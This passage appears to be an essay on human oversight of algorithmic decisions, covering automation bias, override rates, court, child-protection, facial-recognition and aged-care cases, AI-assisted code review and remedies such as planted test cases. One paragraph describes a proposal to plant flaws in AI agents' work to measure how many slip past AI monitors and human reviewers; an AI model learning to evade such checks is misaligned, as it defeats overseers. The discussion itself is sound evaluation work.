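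Comparisons over time can confuse the effect of a score with the effects of other changes in the same years. To avoid this, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, ran what they believe to be the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The state's Supreme Court had ruled in *State v. Loomis* that a risk score may inform a sentence but not determine it. In randomly selected cases, the judge making the first release decision saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores, along with a recommendation. In the other cases, the judge decided without them.

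The early results showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The scores may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) later used data from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that following them automatically would generally have led to worse ones. There seem, then, to have been good reasons to override the recommendations in this court. But this is only one county, and its results do not excuse the pattern in Kentucky.

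### When a child protection tool showed the wrong scores

Allegheny County accidentally created a test similar to experiments in which researchers plant errors. In August 2016, its child protection hotline began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives most calls about possible abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects predictions of whether a child will be taken into care and whether someone will call about the child again. A call screener, who also has the caller's account and the family's records, decides whether to send a social worker. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

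A fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool could overlook a family's earlier contact with child protection. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the score each call should have had and compared it with the one shown on the screen. Most pairs of scores were equal or close, but some were far apart. The researchers note that such faults are common and that organisations seldom disclose them, though this county did.

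The screeners did take the tool into account. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after it arrived, probably because the county had a limited number of social workers, but they chose different calls. Among calls whose recalculated score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%. Yet the screeners sent only 66% of the calls that actually showed the label, and 57% of those that showed it by mistake.

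Screeners were best at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the score should have been higher, and around 30% otherwise. Social workers' visits supported these choices, leading the county to offer services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores in this range had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

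The screeners probably did well because the correct records were still on their computers. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so newer staff might not do as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation of the score might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged people from opening the original records.

Scores that were too high caused more trouble, because screeners did not clearly treat them differently from correct scores except at the top of the scale. Even there, they sent 57% of wrongly labelled calls for investigation, compared with 45% of all calls. Some families may therefore have had an unnecessary visit because of a false label, but the comparison is rough, because a call that scored just under 18 would have been more likely than average to lead to a visit anyway. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a screener whose decision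 agreed with it had corrected a computer fault but may still have been wrong about the family.

### Live facial recognition in London

Police officers on a busy street have much less time than a call screener, and little to go on besides the pictures the software compared. Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police trialled cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. When the software reported a match, officers were supposed to compare the two pictures before stopping anyone. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the ten trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

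Of the 42 matches that could be analysed, officers rejected 16 and believed 26. Four of the people in those 26 matches disappeared into the crowd, and officers checked the identity of the other 22. The software had been right about eight of them and wrong about 14.

Nobody checked whether the 16 matches the officers rejected were wrong. If they all were, the software was right in 8 of 38 matches (21%), leaving aside the four people who got away. The officers' check would then have removed 16 of the 30 false matches and raised the success rate to 8 in 22 (36%). That is useful, but nearly two-thirds of the people whose identity they checked were still the wrong person. Fussey and Murray also noticed a presumption in favour of stopping people once the software had reported a match.

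These numbers are small, and the police have since moved to newer software, so the error rates are out of date. The figures also leave out anyone on the watchlist who walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. An officer who fails to spot such a person makes an omission error that the records don't show.

### What override rates can show

Many organisations know only how often their staff changed the system's output. In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015).

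This rate puts an upper limit on how many of the computer's mistakes the clerks corrected. If the computer gave 10% of people the wrong profile, the clerks corrected at most a tenth of those mistakes. Like any agreement rate, it does not show how many clerks simply deferred to the computer. It also would not count a clerk who disagreed with a profile and changed the answers she had entered until the computer produced a different one.

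The time staff spend on each case can show how they use these systems. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes software at the American health insurer Cigna that compared each claim with the tests and treatments the company accepted for that diagnosis. Doctors then signed refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

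Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so these signatures don't show that a doctor considered the patient. Many of the refusals may still have been correct under Cigna's rules, and Cigna disputed the reporting. A doctor who spends ten minutes on a claim may accept a bad refusal too, so longer reviews would not prove that the check worked.

High override rates are also hard to interpret. Medicare's WISeR reviewers in Texas approved more than half of the requests that failed at the first stage. The reviewers may have been careful, or the first stage may have been so poor that anyone would have noticed its mistakes.

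### Staff who may not change the result

Staff may also follow an algorithm because they have no choice. Since November 2025, Australia has used the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to decide how much government-funded care an older person receives at home. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers, which an algorithm converts into one of eight funding levels. These range from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, according to *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* in the Hindustan Times. Someone placed one level too low can lose between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year.

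Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show that it told assessors, in guidance from October 2025, not to use the override function to change a person's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. They could still use it to recommend some short-term care, such as end-of-life support, or a place in a residential home. In its talking points, the department called the algorithm's result a "recommendation", but its *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) describes decisions about the level of ongoing home support as automated.

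If an assessor thinks a man needs level 4 but the IAT gives him level 3, he gets level 3, even if she has weighed all the evidence and is right. She is not over-relying on the IAT, so a course on automation bias would not help. To find out whether assessors defer to the IAT, the department would have to ask them to record the level they would have chosen.

The department wanted people with the same needs to get the same funding, whoever assessed them. Kentucky's experience with bail shows why inconsistency between decision-makers is a serious concern. But an algorithm can make the same mistake about everyone, and the department had limited evidence that this one was ready to decide alone. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed data from a 2023 trial with about 22,000 assessments. In its report, which is among the released papers, Taylor Fry took into account that a person might still make the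 final funding decision. Its review did not cover whether the system was good enough to remove that person. Taylor Fry also thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before it affected anyone's funding.

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the department had received 834 requests for internal review of IAT decisions by July 2026. That is few compared with the more than 200,000 assessments the department says assessors completed in 2024–25, but people who don't know how the algorithm reached a result may find it hard to challenge.

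In June the department also began letting the official who finalises a decision return an assessment to the assessor if it contains an error, but only once (Egan 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). This helps if the assessor recorded the wrong answer to a question, but not if all the answers are right and the algorithm gives them too little weight.

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office the royal commission had criticised over Robodebt, announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). The Ombudsman's report, released on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). It also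 found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. His objection does not depend on this, because even a very accurate system will sometimes make a mistake that an assessor can see. He made ten recommendations (Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*). One was to change the law so that officials could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases.

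By July 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override the IAT, but the lower house had not. In November a Senate committee was still calling for an immediate change in the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. This suggests that the bill has not become law. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of the algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year.

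### More output than people can review

Even staff who are free to reject an output may be unable to check it if the number of outputs grows faster than the time they have for checking. Software companies have measured this unusually well. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product. These reviewers have a similar job to an operator because they approve work that increasingly comes from an AI system, although they do not decide cases about people.

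*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all the increase. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, they linked AI to a rise of about 1.5 times.

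The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A reviewer approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

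Reviewers did more detailed reviews in April 2026 than in early 2025, even though they commented on a smaller percentage of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. Reviewers commented on 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers had mostly run out of time, but a manager who saw only the approvals might think they had become careless or too trusting.

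The company did not see an obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers replaced people adequately, or many of the earlier human reviews had caught little. He et al. warn that their measures miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company is also unusual in having given its developers unlimited AI tools.

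Evidence from public code suggests that a few people account for much of the unreviewed code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a human review, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so prolific contributors probably caused it. The review rate for "fleet operators", who appear to run many AI agents at once, fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

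*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulties caused by review volume. Developers may have turned to AI because they were already overloaded. In the survey, 89% said they checked whether an AI tool's comments on the code they were reviewing were valid, which gives them more to review.

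### When people catch errors and when they add their own

When a decision has only two possible answers, overriding the software helps if the official is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it. If she overrides it 100 times and is right in 60, she removes 60 errors and adds 40. If she is right in only 40, the organisation ends up with 20 more errors than if she had accepted the software's answers.

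Staff are most likely to improve on the software's decisions when they have evidence that it lacked or misread. The Allegheny screeners had such evidence, and the London officers had very little. But evidence only helps if staff have time to look at it and permission to act on it. Cigna's doctors did not have the time, and Australia's assessors do not have the permission. Kentucky's judges had the evidence and the power to override the software, yet their discretion widened the racial gap. More discretion therefore lets people correct the software's errors but also act on their own prejudices.

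It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because some overrides prevent anyone from seeing whether they were right. A judge who releases someone against the software's recommendation will probably hear about it if he commits a crime, but if she jails someone the software rated as safe, she will never learn whether he would have stayed out of trouble. In child protection, by contrast, a visit can show that a family did not need one, but when a screener drops a call, the county may not learn about the child unless somebody calls again. An organisation that counts only the mistakes it discovers will therefore push judges to be too strict, and may leave screeners too confident about the calls they dropped.

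## Why do people over-rely, and what reduces it?

A caseworker may follow wrong advice because she has stopped looking for mistakes, finds checking too laborious, or trusts the software more than herself. She may also have reasonably decided that checking is not worth the time. A remedy for one of these causes can be useless against another, and some remedies only make people distrust all advice, good or bad.

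### When is a check worth making?

Suppose the imagined agency's software recommends paying or refusing each claim, and is wrong about 5% of them. A wrong decision costs the claimant £1,000. Checking a recommendation against the file takes £15 worth of a caseworker's time and catches 60% of the errors. On average, a check therefore saves claimants

0.05 × 0.6 × £1,000 = £30.

A check saves the claimant £30 on average and costs £15, so the caseworker ought to make it. But if she bears only a tenth of the claimant's loss, through complaints, extra work or a bad conscience, the check saves her just £3. It still costs her the full £15, because the time counts against her daily target. Checking would be worthwhile for her only if she bore at least half of the loss, or if she still bore a tenth but the software were wrong about at least a quarter of all claims.

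If the agency improves the software until it is wrong about only 2% of claims, a check saves £12 on average, which is less than it costs. The caseworker is then right to accept recommendations without checking them, although 20 in every 1,000 claimants will get a wrong decision. With these costs, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 2.5%.

The calculation treats a pound as equally valuable to everyone. Benefit claimants are usually poor, so £1,000 probably matters more to them than to the agency, which would justify checking at a lower error rate. The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly. Suppose one claimant in ten earns wages in cash, and the software is wrong about 11% of their claims and 1% of everyone else's, or 2% overall. A check then saves an average of £66 on a cash worker's claim and £6 on any other. Caseworkers should check the cash workers' claims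 and leave the rest, but they can do this only if somebody has studied the software's mistakes and told them where it goes wrong.

### Targets, justifications and blame

The agency could bring the caseworker's interests closer to the claimants' by counting checks towards her target. Some organisations instead make disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing. In Allegheny County, for example, a call screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case that the software had labelled mandatory, but not to pursue it.

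Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such extra work. They asked 2,784 people online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. Half the participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. The others also had to correct any figure they marked as wrong.

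The extra step made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher with it, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correcting takes effort. They did, but the effort also prevented needless corrections. An agency that stopped asking staff to justify overrides would probably get more good overrides and more bad ones.

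Blame can matter even when checking is easy. Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, an article for the French data protection authority's research lab, points out that staff may find it costly to depart from an algorithm's output if the algorithm would otherwise take the responsibility. Suppose the caseworker suffers the equivalent of a £200 loss when she overrides the software and turns out to be wrong. When she accepts a wrong recommendation, she loses only £50, because she can point to the software. If *p* is the chance that the software is wrong about the claim in front of her, overriding it is safer for her only when

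*p* × £50 > (1 − *p*) × £200,

which means that *p* has to exceed 80%. If both mistakes hurt claimants equally, she should override whenever *p* exceeds 50%. Between 50% and 80%, she will knowingly accept recommendations that are probably wrong. Her manager could reduce the problem by asking her to explain a random sample of her acceptances as well as her overrides, though this remedy seems to be untested.

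In Beck and colleagues' experiment, offering half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10% made no measurable difference. This was a weak test, because the average participant could expect only 7.5p from the bonus for about nine minutes' work. The researchers also suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, in which case no bonus would have helped.

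A bigger stake in the result may do more to reduce over-reliance. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies without the bias, experts did tasks close to their own work. The survey concludes that much of the bias may come from participants who had no reason to check. But the experts also knew more, so their expertise could explain the difference. People with both a stake and expertise can still over-rely, as the radiologists did when they followed wrong suggestions about mammograms.

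### Attention and rare failures

When errors are rare, even a caseworker who wants to check may stop noticing them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on older kinds of automation. They found that people became complacent when they had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Practice alone did not eliminate this complacency. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

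One remedy for over-reliance is to have people do the task themselves from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates the benefit on a computer and treats it as an established experimental finding. In the agency, caseworkers could spend one morning a week deciding claims without the system's recommendations. But the finding comes from people monitoring machines, so it may not apply to people reading files.

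Another remedy is to let people experience an automated system's failures during training. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants who had seen an automated aid give wrong diagnoses in training later checked it more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. This reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

Beck and colleagues' experiment was less encouraging. The first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the other half, but this made no clear difference to how people handled the remaining seven. Participants apparently got no feedback on their answers, though, so anyone who missed the early mistakes could not have learned from them. Training should therefore tell people which outputs were wrong and how they could have known.

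An agency can continue this training on the job with planted test cases. It mixes in claims for which it knows the right answer, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and makes sure the decision never reaches a real claimant. Afterwards it tells the caseworker whether she caught the mistake. Airports similarly use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Planted cases make errors less rare and let the agency measure whether a check really catches 60% of them.

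A score based on a few planted claims is only a rough measure of an individual caseworker. Someone who catches 60% of errors on average could easily catch anywhere from three to nine out of ten. If 20 caseworkers each get ten planted claims, their overall rate will usually be within seven percentage points of the true figure. The agency should use planted claims to judge how well checking works, not to rank its staff.

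Punishing people for missing planted cases would also be awkward. If 5% of the caseworker's claims were planted, the penalty for missing one would have to be about £400 to make checking every claim worthwhile for her. A penalty that large would probably lead her to reject any claim that looked doubtful.

Companies that develop advanced AI face the same problem with their own reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents and measuring the share that gets past both the AI monitors, which already do most of the reviewing, and the human reviewers behind them. According to the paper, no one has yet published such a test of the human reviewers. It also proposes timing each stage from the agent's action through the monitor's flag and the human review to the repair.

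### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can help people find a system's mistakes, but can also make those mistakes more convincing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the system's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. It also cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes people as weighing the effort of using an explanation against the benefit, so they look into it when it is easy to follow and they have something to gain from being right.

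This suggests judging any explanation the agency might add by whether it makes the score easier to check. A note that irregular deposits raised a claimant's score gives the caseworker a reason to believe the score, but to check it she still has to compare six months of payslips with a bank statement. A screen that puts the two side by side and highlights the month where they differ would save her much of that work.

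If such a screen cut the cost of a check from £15 to £5, checking would be worthwhile even at a 2% error rate, where it saves £12. But the caseworker who gains only £3 from a check at the 5% error rate would still be better off skipping it, so the agency would also have to change her target.

Highlighting works best when readers can recognise the error on sight. Beck and colleagues' participants rejected 82% of the figures with a misspelt number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They rejected only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for valid values, although the rules were on the screen. Highlighting these figures would not have helped much, because people had to understand the rule first.

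In a study that *AI Watchdog* cites, people were less likely to rely on a system's wrong answers when it showed part of its solution than when it gave no explanation, and least likely when it showed the complete solution. People who can follow all of the reasoning apparently have a better chance of finding the mistake.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People may also follow wrong advice because they see it before they have formed an opinion. Barot describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which the quality of the advice affected doctors' diagnoses regardless of whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. Barot suggests that the doctors may have been influenced because they had no earlier judgement to compare with the advice, not because they were deferring to the machine.

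The obvious remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a term for any design that makes people think before they can continue. In the best-known test, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that participants in that experiment found the most effective designs frustrating and complex. An agency that chooses software by asking staff what they like may therefore choose the design that protects claimants least.

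The 2021 experiment used an AI that gave short recommendations, while newer systems often produce long documents. Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on such documents. They showed 214 online participants plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks, and planted an error in three of them. Participants judged how ready each draft was for use, answered a question about the plan, and then judged the draft again. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to say what would happen if a step in the plan changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

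The group that looked for assumptions accepted wrong drafts significantly less often than the group that imagined changes, but neither group differed significantly from the control group after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that asking about assumptions works better than asking about changes, but weak evidence that either question works better than none. As in 2021, people were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the question about changes as more helpful, although the group that answered it accepted the most wrong drafts.

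Forcing can also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Employers would probably most want the methods to help these people.

Another drawback of deciding first, Barot points out, is that people may be reluctant to change their decision, even when the system is right.

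The agency could have the caseworker and the software decide each claim separately, then have another person settle disagreements without knowing which answer was the software's. That way, the choice isn't left to a caseworker defending her own answer. In the earlier example, the caseworker and the software disagreed about 220 of the 1,000 claims, so more than a fifth would need another decision. This is too expensive for routine claims but may be reasonable for accusations of fraud.

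### Trust and self-confidence

Committing to an answer before seeing the computer's does little for someone who assumes that the computer knows better. Lee and Moray's 1992 study of people running a simulated pasteurisation plant found, as Rosbach and colleagues summarise it, that people who trust the automation more than their own judgement are more likely to go along with it. This would explain why a new caseworker may defer to software that an experienced colleague ignores, even if both trust it equally.

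Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Lee and others that found a similar pattern with generative AI. People with more confidence in the AI put less effort into critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves kept scrutinising the AI. This is only a correlation, and self-confidence is useful only when it is justified. Barot notes that experts rely on algorithms less than novices, but can also become overconfident.

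Caseworkers could decide better when to trust the software over their own judgment if the agency told them how often they and the software were each right on different types of claim. Knowing that the software cannot read letters would help the caseworker in the earlier example more than knowing that it is 90% accurate.

A general warning is much easier to give and can also reduce over-reliance. In the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and warnings made them less likely to adopt its bias. Because the researchers invented the images and diseases to rule out prior knowledge, participants had to learn the task while a biased system advised them. A warning may have less effect on a doctor with years of practice. It may also have little effect on someone in a hurry, such as Skitka's students,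 who followed most of the wrong instructions despite a warning.

The EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing those systems stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that vendors may treat this as a duty to display a notice. They may also have an incentive to design systems that encourage people to reject too much of the output, because the Act mentions the danger of excessive trust but not of excessive distrust. The paper accepts that lawmakers may have made this omission deliberately, if they would rather tolerate human mistakes than let machines take over decisions.

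Longer training may do better than a notice, although the evidence is indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. After wrong advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Cadets were no more likely than the public to follow correct advice. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the difference may come as much from who goes there as from what it teaches.

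### Loss of skill

The best clinical evidence on the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

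This would be a worrying loss over such a short period, but the Polish study had no comparison group, so a different mix of patients or seasonal variation may explain part of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

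| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues took account of who performed each colonoscopy, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before, so they had neither lost skill nor learned from the software. Without that adjustment, they seem to have kept some of their improvement, because three of the seven performed no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and these three had found fewer polyps than average from the start.

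The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. AI did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, so they may not have depended on it enough to lose anything. The confidence interval for their results also includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a moderate loss can't be ruled out. The inexperienced doctors reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and the extra practice could have hidden a decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later performance, but it compared only six doctors.

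A loss of skill would matter to the agency because checks would catch a smaller share of errors. At a 5% error rate, a £15 check is worth making only if it catches at least 30% of errors. A caseworker who falls below that level should stop checking, although it is better to restore her skill. Regular mornings without recommendations might restore it and keep her attentive, but the colonoscopy studies did not test how much practice is enough. Staff who join after the software arrives may never acquire the skill.

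### When people ignore good advice

Many professionals do not look at the advice. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) cites a review in which clinicians used decision support in only 34.2% of the events where it was available. Some of them were probably sure of the answer and had little to gain, so this figure does not measure under-reliance. It is easier to call it a mistake when people reject good advice because they have seen the system fail, because it raises too many false alarms, or because they overestimate themselves. People may also prefer their own judgment if their organisation will hold them responsible for any mistake, whatever the software recommended.

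Giving people some control may help. After their work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its forecasts slightly. The adjustments can make the forecasts worse, but this does little harm if people would otherwise ignore a good model. Making recommendations easier to check should also help, because it lets a sceptic confirm that a recommendation is right.

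Many remedies for over-reliance do not distinguish between good and bad advice. The comparisons below include results for both, but only the two experimental ones can show what caused the difference.

| Comparison | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who did not have to enter a correct value, against those who did (Beck and colleagues) | They rejected more | They also rejected more |
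| People sceptical of AI, against people who liked it (Beck and colleagues) | They rejected more | They also rejected more |
| Clinicians familiar with such systems, against those less familiar (Jacobs and others, cited by Barot) | They followed it less | They also followed it less |
| Participants asked about assumptions, against those asked about changes (Ghosh and colleagues) | They accepted it less | No significant difference |
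| West Point cadets, against the public (*What is Human in Judgment?*) | They followed it less | They were no readier to follow it |

In the first three comparisons, people became less likely to follow advice, whether it was good or bad. Whether this improves decisions depends on how often the advice is wrong. The sceptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment were more accurate overall, but the researchers judged them on seven figures, four of which were wrong, a far higher error rate than in any useful system.

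Suppose a sceptical caseworker rejects ten more of every 100 wrong recommendations than her colleague, and five more of every 100 right ones. At the experiment's error rate, 400 of 700 recommendations would be wrong, so she would prevent 40 mistakes and add 15. At the agency, where 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, she would prevent five mistakes and add about 48 for every 1,000 recommendations.

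## Can a human in the loop replace review of the system?

Even an appropriately sceptical caseworker sees only one claim at a time, so she cannot review the system as a whole. Lawmakers in many countries nevertheless rely on people like her to make automated decisions safe. A human in the loop has several uses, but the evidence gives little reason to accept one in place of a system review.

### Green's argument

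In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on the role of people in government decisions made with algorithms. He sorted them into three groups by their main requirement.

| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits or safeguards for decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | The EU's data protection law | A token signature is enough to avoid them |
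| A person must have discretion | 14 | Canada's rules for federal decisions with a high impact | People often use their discretion badly |
| Human involvement must be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody has defined the word, and its usual ingredients don't work well |

Laws that limit solely automated decisions do not cover most of the controversial cases, because a judge or official usually makes the final decision. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review afterwards. Green objects that this relies on people whom the decision has already harmed to request the review, when they may not know that they can.

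His evidence against discretion includes experiments in which people rejected accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice, and cases where American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants. He also cites the London facial recognition trials, although the officers there probably rejected many false matches too.

Policies on meaningful involvement generally call for an overseer who understands the system, considers all the relevant information and is free to disagree. Green objects that judges are already free to disagree, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that automation bias persists after training. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score also led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A record of overrides would not show this, because a judge who has come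 to care more about risk will see less reason to override.

Green's reading of the evidence is somewhat too pessimistic. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies of laypeople, and the later results from Dane County suggest that the judge there did better than she would have by following every recommendation. But his argument does not depend on human oversight always failing. If oversight helps in one court and does harm in another, an agency needs to find out which it does in its own workplace. None of the policies Green studied required an agency to test how people worked with an algorithm before introducing it.

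Green's second claim is that oversight requirements legitimise bad systems by reassuring the public and lawmakers, who then ask fewer questions about whether the systems are accurate or should be used at all. This claim is harder to prove than the first, and Green supports it mainly with examples.

### Loomis and the Austrian job centres

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court allowed judges to use COMPAS as long as they exercised discretion, and required a list of concerns about the software's errors and biases to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

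Green finds this reasoning circular. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no point in having them if they may only support sentences that judges would have passed anyway. He slightly overstates the contradiction, because a score could tip a few close cases without determining the sentence on its own. His practical objection is stronger. The court relied on judges to limit the score's influence, without evidence that they could, when it might have asked whether the score was good enough to show them.

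The Austrian Public Employment Service used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers received. According to Green, the service praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics pointed to its limitations, the service called the result only a "second opinion" that a person had to review. Both descriptions can be true, because a program can be precise on average and still wrong about a particular job seeker. But human review is reassuring only if staff catch a good share of the mistakes, and the very low override rate in Poland's job centres is a reason to doubt that they do.

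To distinguish real oversight from rubber-stamping, European and British guidance cited by Green treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the system too often. Setting a target for overrides would backfire. If the imagined agency's software is wrong about 50 of 1,000 claims, and a manager tells caseworkers to override it in 100, at least 50 of those overrides will be mistakes. Green would rather improve or stop using a system that needs so many corrections.

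He adds that even perfect oversight could do harm by making an unjust system seem more respectable. Facial recognition that always identified the right person would still let the police track people. This is a serious argument against some uses of algorithms, but it applies equally to audits, which can also make an objectionable system work better. Neither an overseer nor an auditor can settle the underlying question of what governments should do at all.

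### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. This protects the organisation and the vendor, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In Green's example, Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. Representatives of the three companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed them, saying that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

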